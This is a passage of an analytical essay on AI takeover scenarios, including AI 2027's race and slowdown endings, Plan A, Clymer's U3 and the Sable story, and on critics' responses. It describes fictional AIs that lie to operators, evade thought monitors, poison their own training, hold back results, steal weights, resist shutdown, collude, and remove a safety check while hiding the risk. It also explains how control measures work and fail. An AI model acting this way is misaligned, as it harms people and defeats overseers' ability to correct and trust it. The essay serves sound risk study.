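*AI 2027* gives the number of games but not how they ended. If players had chosen to continue in 15 of 25 games, and the games were a fair sample, the underlying rate could be from about 40% to 80%. The sample would be less fair if players knew the scenario. Other groups have written up their results. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which players acted as senior national security officials and recommended how the US government should respond to an AI crisis. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios, the project supports the worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.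 This gives the vote some independent support, though people play rivals in this game too.

### Would people be even less careful?

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Max Harms criticises the human side of the story in detail. The views are his own, not MIRI's. He admired the scenario and thought the race ending was the only realistic one, though he expected events to happen slightly later. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

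Harms's main complaint is that the people in the story are too sensible. He expected several AIs at the level of Agent-3 to try to escape, lie to their operators and fall into researchers' traps, and almost nobody except alignment researchers to care. Alarms would be frequent but ambiguous, so people in power would learn to ignore them. An AI that sometimes behaved badly and sometimes cooperated very well would remind managers of a human employee, and they would respond with better management. He also doubted that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as the slowdown ending requires. Leaders used to leading people would ask for closer oversight, when they might need to build a different kind of mind. He did not hold this view firmly, since people who think more like engineers might influence these leaders.

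If Harms is right, people could keep giving AIs more autonomy even if the AIs behaved less well than they do in most of these stories. People could get used to an AI's misconduct, much as the public in Christiano's 2021 story got used to alarms. A warning shot would then help only if nobody could explain it away.

The scenario already partly reflects this view. After the vote, the alignment team's urgent memos join a pile that the company is ignoring, and Harms called that passage "spot-on". The disagreement is mostly about how many people outside the company would react. In AI 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak, and the scenario presents this as part of a massive backlash. Harms points out that the vast majority still would not be taking it seriously. Both descriptions fit the 20% figure. The vote depends more on whether the backlash sways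 the ten people on the committee, and in the race ending it doesn't sway enough of them.

MIRI also published Harms's objection to the scenario having a single company in the lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. Harms thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were much closer together and would stay close as researchers changed jobs and ideas leaked. A closer race would make it harder for any one company to pause. But the US government can order all American companies to pause together, which it cannot do to the Chinese company DeepCent, so domestic rivalry should be easier to restrain than rivalry with China.

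Harms also doubted that the vote would settle much. He expected Agent-4 to foresee the risk of a shutdown, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*, and to protect itself in advance. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a story, likewise starts from the idea that Agent-4 might resist. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already addressed this in a note to the original scenario. They thought Agent-4 would lose more than it gained by escaping, since people would eventually notice, but they conceded that they could be wrong. For example, Agent-4 would have less to lose by trying to escape if its company, racing its rivals, would respond with only hasty fixes.

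Some readers worried that publishing such a story could help bring it about. Harms agreed that people should not assume they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible, but he thought forecasters should still say what they expect. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope the story does not come true. The worry applies most directly to the vote, because the majority's argument depends on what they expect DeepCent to do. In the story, China had already sought an arms control treaty that summer, and American diplomats had not taken up the offer.

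## The slowdown ending and Plan A: autonomy granted after inspection

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee hears the same case against Agent-4 and votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. AI still ends up running much of the economy and advising governments, but this time on people's behalf, because OpenBrain's researchers look for evidence of what their models are thinking before handing over more work.

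### Questioning Agent-4

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first because several committee members still want to race. It starts by locking the shared memory that half a million copies use to exchange thoughts. The copies then have to write to one another in English on the office messaging system, where weaker models can read every message. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely.

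The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. Every version answers that the work is too complicated for people to understand. But the researchers are specialists and keep asking about details, and the versions start to contradict one another. Using a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies, the researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inside of a neural network. It had hidden this so that it could build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

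Detectives question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. Suspects who tell the truth will agree without planning, but those who lie need preparation or luck. If two copies picked at random from ten plausible false answers to each of five follow-up questions, they would match on all five only once in 100,000 tries. Copies of one model don't pick at random, as their shared excuse shows, so the real chance of a match would be higher. Matching answers would still be better evidence than another passed test. The careful schemers in the earlier arithmetic never slipped because they only had to behave well, but Agent-4 has to give a consistent account of things it has already done.

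This step is plausible because the method could work on a real AI that had told many lies and had no chance to prepare. It would work less well on one that had lied little. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a note that Agent-4 might not have needed to lie much to make its successor loyal.

### Reading the next model's thoughts

OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in written English. Agent-4 did much of its thinking in strings of numbers that people could not read. During training, OpenBrain avoids rewarding Safer-1 for thoughts that look nice, since an AI that loses points for writing down a bad plan may just learn not to write it down. Software also rewords the thoughts as Safer-1 reasons, to disrupt any hidden code, and on large tasks separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

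Safer-1 is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same as before. OpenBrain can use it anyway, because people reading its thoughts would notice any substantial plot. OpenBrain's trust now depends on being able to read the model's reasoning rather than on the model's good behaviour. But Safer-1 makes AI research only about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so it takes three and a half months to match a month of Agent-4's progress.

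Some evidence outside the story supports this. *AI 2027* cites work by OpenAI researchers whose models cheated a grading system during training. The researchers caught the cheating partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. The agents that cheated on OpenAI's hacking benchmark in 2026 also left a readable record. Both cases support using an untrusted AI while people watch its thoughts, but neither shows that an AI whose thoughts look good has good goals.

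The next model, Safer-2, depends on that further claim. OpenBrain tries many training methods, reads each resulting model's thoughts to see how far they depart from the Spec, and continues until a method seems to produce the right goals. Suppose that one method in 50 works, and that OpenBrain overlooks the problem in 2% of misaligned models. Out of 50 models, it would approve the good one and, on average, about one of the 49 bad ones. An approved model would have only about an even chance of being aligned. Christiano's warning about rewarding systems that seem nice therefore also applies to choosing models by their thoughts, unless OpenBrain hardly ever misses a misaligned one.

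Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the search succeeds. By January 2028, Safer-2 is transparent, aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October, a delay of roughly three months.

### When people can no longer read the thoughts

Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and people can't follow its reasoning directly. Safer-2 can, so OpenBrain relies on it to check Safer-3. The plan is to repeat this indefinitely, with each AI overseeing a more powerful successor while people read the safety cases and argue about them. If each AI had a 95% chance of passing on the right goals, and nobody repaired failures, a chain of ten handovers would succeed about 60% of the time.

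By February the chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Safer-3 sets out several strategies, including a compromise with China. It also reports some uncertainty about whether people could lose control of later models and estimates that more time would reduce the risk, but the President chooses to race.

Safer-4 follows in April and is vastly more intelligent than any human. Its safety case seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests. Some of the alignment team beg for more time but are refused because DeepCent is close behind, the same argument that decided the vote in the race ending. This ending goes well because Safer-2 really was aligned and its successors stayed aligned, but by April nobody at OpenBrain could have confirmed this independently.

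Events in China show that the later checks are unreliable without the earlier ones. DeepCent's staff suspect that their own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but they can't slow down without falling further behind, so they adopt a quick alignment method that seems good to everyone present. Chinese leaders don't fully trust its successor, DeepCent-2, at first, but it advises the government for a while and produces plenty of convincing evidence that it is trustworthy. When American diplomats offer a set of tests designed by Safer-4, the Chinese run them and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres. DeepCent-2 is completely misaligned, and a month later it secretly offers to betray China.

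In June 2028, the American and Chinese governments each have an AI with a good record and favourable test results. The Americans' only real advantage is that their researchers could read an earlier model's thoughts for a few months.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point. They endorse the vote to slow down, but they say the ending is not a recommendation and that they disagree with many of the choices in it. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a "hail mary pass", meaning a desperate long shot. The ending also depends on the President, who effectively shuts down the five American AI projects trailing OpenBrain and has most of their computing power sold to it. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Without this help, OpenBrain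 might have lost the race because of its three-month detour.

### Plan A: containment before trust

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the advice as slowing everything down, although AI in the scenario still matches the best human experts by the mid-2030s.

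Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Both countries move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other side can audit, and they raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as top human geniuses and put huge numbers of them to work. The argument that this can be done safely relies on control techniques like those Cotra recommends. The data centres' network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned AIs, under extreme precautions, to find out whether an AI at this level could hack or talk its way out.

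The inspectors in Plan A mainly need to know what their AIs can do, whereas OpenBrain's managers needed to know what Agent-4 wanted. Abilities are easier to test than goals, though a scheming AI might hide some of its ability. Alexander accepts that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, and gives this as the reason for not building one yet.

People extend trust later and in stages. Early research aims to make the AIs honest enough to work on alignment without faking it. The AIs then spend the equivalent of tens of billions of researcher-years on alignment. In the best case, this leads to a new kind of AI whose alignment people can prove mathematically. Once people are "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and other leaders still set policy, but an AI controls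 the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Superintelligence must meet a still higher standard. If the AIs say meeting it will take until 2100, Alexander thinks people should wait.

### Conditions for handing over

An alignment supplement by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, gives more precise conditions. Greenblatt and Larsen call the supplement a very rough draft, and they wrote it for a worse situation, Plan C, in which there is no treaty and a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. They think the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. Their conditions are what a company in a hurry could manage, so people with Plan A's extra years should be able to set stricter ones.

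Greenblatt and Larsen advise the company to stop increasing general capability once its AI could take over AI research and safety research if it were aligned. The company should then use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough to do so. The supplement draws on Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which defines deferring to AIs as letting them do almost all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must be aligned and competent enough to align the next generation, buy more time and choose a sensible strategy.

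Greenblatt adds a demanding condition that the AIs should be good enough to make their successors more aligned, wise and competent than themselves. He calls this state the "Basin of Good Deference". If the AIs met this condition, small faults would shrink from one generation to the next, and the 60% figure above would be too pessimistic. Otherwise, faults would grow, and each generation would be less likely to report them.

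Greenblatt and Larsen want the handover to be a deliberate decision at a known moment, but they don't expect companies to do it this way. They predict that companies will follow the dependence route, in which they keep building more capable AI, pass the relevant thresholds, and in practice hand over control as people become too slow to follow events. They also think companies will tend to hand over too late because of a misplaced desire to keep people involved. They argue that people who can't follow the work slow it down without making it much safer. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to go faster could make the same argument, so an independent check is needed on whether the AI is ready.

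### Who decides that the AI is ready

Plan A relies on publicity for its independent check. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a rule of "total research transparency". Frontier training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Outside researchers and rival governments could then look for the flawed assumptions that the lone critic in the race ending could not investigate. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this transparency as the main way the countries would decide on regulation.

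However, the plan leaves the final judgement open. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the scenario's authors tells a critic that the team debated how much structure to impose and chose to let governments decide case by case. Nobody has defined "very certain" as a probability or named the people who would have to be certain. The scenario does consider a version of events in which people approve flawed safety cases.

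### What people could take back

Under Plan A, people could still stop the process before the handover. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the Kokotajlo interview, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. If the deal broke down, a system of "mutually assured compute destruction" would let the parties destroy one another's AI chips.

There would be chips to destroy because the plan allows so much progress in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. This would hardly matter to someone who already thought extinction 99% likely, but it would matter a great deal if the risk without Plan A was only 10% because limited computing power would have kept progress slow. Destroying the chips would help, but people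 would still know the published research, as a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the Alignment Forum announcement, pointed out. The commenter also argued that people this unsure of the right policy should prefer plans they can amend.

The handover has to be hard to undo, because an AI's veto over nuclear weapons could not stop a coup if the plotters could switch the AI off. People therefore need much stronger evidence for this step than for using the AIs under guard, and the years under guard provide only some of it. An AI that behaves well while other AIs watch everything it does may behave differently once it controls the missiles, which is Karnofsky's King Lear problem. A mathematical proof of alignment might solve this. Without one, people in 2040 would be in a similar position to Bostrom's researchers outside the sandbox, though with far better instruments.

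### Objections to the handover

Many readers thought 2040 was too soon for the handover. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the scenario, would prefer a slower one, and Zvi reports that he and its writers would too. The writers chose not to wait longer because the deal might not last. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. He also expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a cheating government could use to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Rivalry therefore still limits how long people can spend checking the AIs, though the limit is now years instead of weeks.

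In remarks that Zvi quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI objects to the inspection itself, saying that people who work on alignment together with AIs will probably converge on wrong answers. He suspects that the honest answer is to back away from superintelligence built with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to accept it. But he thinks the attempt could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down, and he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. Plan A allows people to keep waiting, which partly answers his objection, but it can't ensure that they will after ten years of work and enormous economic growth. Kokotajlo himself, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, does not expect people to solve alignment in time as things stand.

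Another objection is that AIs could fail in a way that a search for scheming would miss. *AI 2040 Plan A* relies on AIs to help settle questions such as which experiences count as suffering, and a ban on torture would depend on the answer. A commenter saw problems with this. One author replied that the AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, and that using them is basically the right approach. The author also agreed that making AIs this competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". The hope in Plan A is that many people will have access to roughly human-level AIs for years and will make progress in that time.

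The admission matters because people reading an AI's thoughts can catch a lie, but they can catch an honest mistake only if they know enough to recognise it. Developers can train an AI to write good code by running the code, but they have no comparable way to grade its answers about suffering. An AI could want exactly what its makers hoped, pass every inspection, and still get such a question wrong after people had given it the final say. Extra years will help only if people can recognise a better answer.

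### Checks missing from the race ending

In the race ending, the committee chose between shelving Agent-4 and continuing at almost full speed. The slowdown ending contains an option less disruptive than shelving. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for a time and exposes it by locking the shared memory, hiring outsiders and questioning old copies separately, which takes less than a month by the scenario's calendar. A committee that refused a long pause could still have asked for these steps. The chief executive's compromise added extra training and better monitoring, but nothing that made Agent-4 explain its past work.

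OpenBrain also let Agent-4 guard its own network, whereas Plan A uses AIs from rival companies and countries as guards. This should make collusion harder but doesn't rule it out, and rival guards are useful as long as at least one of them would report the others. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 makes a deal with Safer-4 without its owners' knowledge, and the White House learns of it only because Safer-4 is honest.

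Greenblatt and Larsen want evidence that an AI is not scheming before people defer to it. This reverses the burden of proof behind the committee's October 2027 vote, when those who wanted to keep using Agent-4 argued that the evidence against it was inconclusive. But even in the slowdown ending, the alignment team's doubts about Safer-4 are set aside as soon as DeepCent gets close. Meeting a stricter standard takes time. In Plan A, that time comes from a treaty with China, but the President turns down a treaty of this kind in the race ending.

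## Takeover stories of 2025 and 2026 in which trust matters less

In several takeover stories from 2025 and 2026, the AI has hardly any time to earn trust, or people have openly stopped trusting it. These stories are useful for judging how much a takeover plot depends on trust. The important details in each are how much the AI can reach at the decisive moment, who gave it that access, and whether they did so because it had behaved well.

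### Clymer's research workforce

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years* in February 2025. He presents it as a nightmare he finds plausible, but says he doesn't expect AI to advance as fast or be as hard to control as it is in the story.

The fictional company OpenEye trains a model, U3, which becomes its research workforce. U3 does well in safety tests, so the results give the staff no particular reason to stop, although an AI that recognised the tests would do well too. The staff go from doing research to managing it. They look at U3's output but mostly stop following how it got there, partly because they can no longer easily read its reasoning.

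U3 works inside OpenEye's computer systems and writes much of the code that runs on them. It uses this position to run copies of itself that nobody monitors. Later it spreads beyond the company, and war and engineered disease kill most of humanity.

OpenEye gives U3 this access mainly because U3 is so useful, and it treats the good test results as permission. A company that wanted the research done would have a strong reason to retrain a failing model until it passed, so the tests could delay the handover but probably not prevent it. Cotra's Alex gains power in much the same way, except that Magma has to release it first. OpenEye only has to keep using U3 in-house, so there is no release for anyone to block.

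Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, counts Clymer's story among several that assume fairly competent people. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Kendiukhov suspects that many of these stories are for readers who doubt that AI could defeat a careful civilisation. If so, U3's stealth is partly a concession to sceptics, since a clumsier AI could take control from a more careless company.

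### Sable: one night at full scale

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a model that a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better when it runs on more machines, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words.

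Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has no direct internet access during the run. It spends part of the time on the mathematics and the rest learning and improving how it thinks. After an hour, its thoughts have changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring can no longer reliably detect thoughts of escape.

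Sable realises that it could accomplish more if it escaped. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's successful work, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and the training makes those thoughts part of every later copy. It solves a few problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because that would attract too much attention. The engineers are pleased and train it as planned. Days later they release Sable to corporate customers. The copies on the customers' networks start to coordinate, steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from Galvanic, and set up a copy that nobody watches.

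During the run, Galvanic gives Sable a huge amount of computing power and a way to influence its own training, both as a normal part of development. Galvanic is running Sable at this scale for the first time, to find out what it can do, so Sable has no record of good behaviour at this scale.

Galvanic does trust its safeguards. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison of the book with a video version, quotes a passage saying that the company's half-dozen tricks for preventing escape had all been "validated against previous AI models". Like the public in Bostrom's scenario, Galvanic extrapolates from weaker machines to a stronger one, assuming that alarms that worked on earlier models will work on Sable.

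People could not have done the monitoring themselves. By the book's figures, Sable's reasoning that night runs to more than a trillion number-strings. If each were worth one English word, a person reading sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to read them all. A thousand reviewers would need fourteen years, and they couldn't understand the strings. The lack of human review at Galvanic is therefore not a result of staff growing careless.

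The release to customers is a more ordinary case of people loosening their control. In the story, Sable needs the release to get out, so being run at scale is not quite enough. But Galvanic decides on it within days, after one good night of mathematics, a record that would hardly persuade a cautious person. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that the release was not essential. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the story. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable might have become superintelligent straight away.

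Sable escapes first and then uses its power to make people depend on it, whereas in Christiano's scenario AI gains power because people have come to depend on it. Galvanic releases a smaller model, Sable-mini, without knowing that Sable has secretly replaced it with a model of its own design. Sable then causes a pandemic, and soon every GPU in the world is running Sable-mini to work out treatments for individual patients. So many workers die that resistance to automation disappears.

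Recent history gives some support to the early part of the story. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of the book, people around 2005 said nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI access to the internet. Companies have since done so routinely because it makes AI more useful, before anyone had established that the systems were aligned. But those systems were much weaker than Sable, and the companies could reasonably think little was at stake.

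### Is Galvanic careful or careless?

In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they gave Galvanic AI supervisors and traps so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. But they expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful, and those are the ones that matter, because a superintelligence still gets built if three responsible companies refuse and a fourth goes ahead.

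This argument depends very little on misplaced trust. Suppose each of four companies has an 80% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold back is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Most companies could judge the danger correctly and disaster would still be more likely than not. In practice, the companies would influence one another, and a government could restrain all of them at once, so the real figure might be higher or lower.

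In If Anyone Builds It's *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, however, Yudkowsky and Soares call the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity one of the weakest points in the story. Galvanic could have declined to connect so many GPUs. A sufficiently paranoid company would shut Sable down at the first warning signs and give up if they persisted after a few clever fixes, instead of trying more fixes until the signs disappeared. In a sense, they say, the point of no return is when Galvanic sees the signs and continues. The plot therefore includes a human decision that could have gone the other way, but Galvanic makes it before Sable has earned anyone's confidence.

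They defend the realism of that decision by pointing out that companies already scale up models that show warning signs. This real-world behaviour is a fairly good reason to expect companies to take some risk, but it is weaker evidence that a company would continue after signs as serious as Sable's.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, finds the carelessness in the Sable story seriously implausible. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing of a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, hundreds of corporate customers are just as uncritical, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Kraus argues that job losses, scams and other visible harms would probably have alarmed people long before then, and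 that researchers who noticed an AI thinking in a language they couldn't interpret might treat that as a reason to stop.

Galvanic has monitors and traps, so the criticism that it does no real testing is fair mainly for the few days between the run and the release. A month of hard questioning before the release might have changed the plot. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 in less than a month, although it has a long history of lies to investigate, while Galvanic would have had only one night of Sable's.

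In the video version, AI in Context made Sable more like current models, so it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. This suggests that the story doesn't need a breakthrough in how AI works. But reasoning in text also makes the same period easier to monitor, so the plan would go unnoticed only if Galvanic were more careless or Sable were better at disguising its thoughts.

Clara Collier raises a different objection in *More Was Possible*, a review for *Asterisk* magazine, arguing that the book depends on AI jumping rapidly from below human ability to far above it, and barely defends this assumption. If AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. In the Sable story, Galvanic would have run slightly weaker models on earlier nights, and some of them would have tried the same thing and failed where the engineers could see it.

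Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until people have already lost control. He agrees that studying weaker AIs helps, but argues that an AI that tries to take over and fails can't show how people would cope with one strong enough to succeed. He compares this to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers can learn a lot from earlier spacecraft but still have only one chance.

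Harms makes a good case that the danger doesn't require a sudden jump. But the speed of improvement matters to the Sable plot because it determines how much evidence Galvanic has before the run. If improvement were slow, the engineers would have seen more evidence and would need a stronger reason to continue, such as fear of a rival or a long record of reassuring results. The plot would then be more like those in which trust matters.

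According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending of their story, which they compare to losing to a strong chess computer whose moves nobody can foresee. The story therefore mostly assumes Galvanic's decisions, and the main argument for the ending is in the chapters on why alignment is hard.

### Agent-4 after people stop trusting it

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, AIs more persuasive, and the US government more competent.

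Competing companies release powerful models early, and one model causes a clear warning shot. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 to update its drug-dispensing software. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die after receiving extra doses. NeuroMorph finds that the model had identified the risk but told nobody. It withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. It also discovers that cheating by its models had seemed to decline largely because it had become harder to spot, as the worried employee in Karnofsky's story suspected. Congress requires companies to hand over their best models for national security testing.

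The government is already alert when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its records, and it points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, reasoning that it is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

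This is a lenient standard for such a powerful system. In the earlier worked example, the *AI 2027* committee faced a 31% chance that Agent-4 was scheming, and a President who waited for 50% would have kept it running. The outcome here is better because the evidence is stronger and the country has another model it can use.

The shutdown also comes too late. Agent-4 had been helping with OpenBrain's cybersecurity and had let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent's staff give this copy to their own model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 already handles DeepCent's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly join forces.

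The scenario's author, who signs as Steven, explains in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that DeepCent's staff trust Deep-1 more than Agent-4 because Agent-4 is American. Yet Deep-1 is a retrained copy of the stolen Agent-2. The staff are right to suspect Agent-4, but they rely on another misaligned AI to guard against it.

### Bargaining with an AI that nobody trusts

DeepCent also shuts Agent-4 down, but by then Agent-4 has copied itself onto other computers. It publishes its weights online and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, and that without Agent-4's help they will become permanent dependants of an American superintelligence. It offers to let them watch everything it does and switch it off if it ever acts against their national interest.

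The United States threatens diplomatic and trade penalties against any country that hosts Agent-4. It also offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let inspectors search their large data centres. More than a dozen countries refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4.

None of their leaders has to believe that Agent-4 is aligned. A president who thought it was probably misaligned could still accept the offer if refusing seemed certain to leave the country under a foreign power's control. This is the competition route, with governments in place of companies. The right to switch Agent-4 off also gives them less control than it seems to, because copies are running in many other places.

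Good results start to matter again once a country has accepted Agent-4. Governments use it cautiously at first, for low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals, then helps the police fight crime, and crime falls sharply in countries that let it help the police. As war begins to look likely, many countries put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. The scenario attributes this mainly to desperation, though Agent-4's apparent success may make the decision easier. Agent-4 hacks into military software in countries that keep it out of their armed forces, so refusing to trust it gives them only limited protection.

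Even with all this access, Agent-4 and Deep-2 (formerly Deep-1) estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start a wider war, they offer Elara-3 a settlement. They would leave Earth alone if Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

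The deal is very good for the misaligned AIs. They estimate that fighting would give them a 10% chance of everything, while the deal gives them 75% of space if it holds. If people cared only about their average share of space, they should reject the deal, since a 90% chance of keeping everything is worth much more than a guaranteed quarter. People accept because a war could kill enormous numbers of them, and losing it could end humanity. The AIs' bargaining power comes from the harm they could do, so it doesn't depend on anyone trusting them.

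The bargain needs enforcement. At first the countries use physical measures that inspectors can see, such as shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. This does too much economic damage to last, so the AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. Shutting down a rival's data centre removes the need to trust its AI, but Consensus-1 brings back the need for trust because people cannot check what its designers have built into it. Most governments don't know that it will also enforce the division of space, though the White House does because Elara-3 reported the negotiations honestly.

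Elara-3 gains its authority through both trust and urgency. It looks more trustworthy as testing continues, and Elaris runs it under strict controls. But the President gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power partly because China has taken the lead and he sees no time for further deliberation. Elara-3 turns out to be aligned, but if the President had been wrong about it, a misaligned AI would have been negotiating for the United States.

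### Would governments behave like this?

Daniel Kokotajlo commented that the scenario was a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. He also conceded that Agent-4 accepting its shutdown without a fight was a flaw in the original slowdown ending.

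A reader doubted that four hospital deaths would change policy, and guessed it would take about 10,000. Even then, the reader expected the public to demand less AI instead of better-aligned AI. Steven answered that job losses and direct experience of powerful models would also alarm people, and that defence and intelligence officials tend to notice such risks earlier than the public. He also saw a substantial chance that the government's response would be inadequate or misguided.

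This disagreement matters because a close race has opposite effects on oversight. It makes each company more reluctant to slow down, but it also brings capable models into public use sooner, where people can see their failures. Steven gives the second effect more weight in the story, partly because OpenBrain devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment even when its rivals are far behind. If the public ignored the hospital deaths, a close race would only make companies more reluctant to slow down.

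Other readers questioned the deal. One asked how the AIs could prove their strength to Elara-3 without revealing the weapons they were hiding. Steven replied that the AIs would attack at once if the talks failed, so Elara-3 would have little time to use the information. Another reader expected the United States to keep Agent-4 as a secret weapon instead of destroying it. The government would then be keeping a system for its usefulness despite having already judged it to be misaligned.

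The writer acknowledges choosing the branch in which the treaty holds partly because it was easier to model. The handovers to host countries are better supported than the peaceful ending. Countries often rely on weapons and technology from powers they distrust when they fear another power more, although a foreign supplier doesn't usually control whether the weapon fires.

### Careless people and clumsy AIs

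In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay posted on LessWrong in March 2026, Kendiukhov argues that people writing about AI risk have neglected futures in which the human response is extremely incompetent. He thinks AI could cause a catastrophe without hiding as well or bargaining as cleverly as the AIs in other takeover stories.

Kendiukhov builds on John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which describes two main ways early advanced AI could lead to disaster. The AI could scheme, or it could produce plausible but worthless alignment research that people mistake for a solution. Kendiukhov adds a third possibility, in which AIs only slightly better than people at relevant tasks pursue bad goals in dangerous ways, and people can recognise both. Some people help them openly, out of ideology, excitement or greed. Others raise the alarm but lack the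 power to act, while those with the power are busy or have been told the concern is exaggerated.

Kendiukhov's possible failures include a government ordering a company to turn off its safety filters to help industry, and a company leaving out an alignment technique because it would add 2% to costs. Neither the government nor the company needs a record of good behaviour to justify its decision. A trust ratchet may not even be involved, because people can't loosen a check they never put in place.

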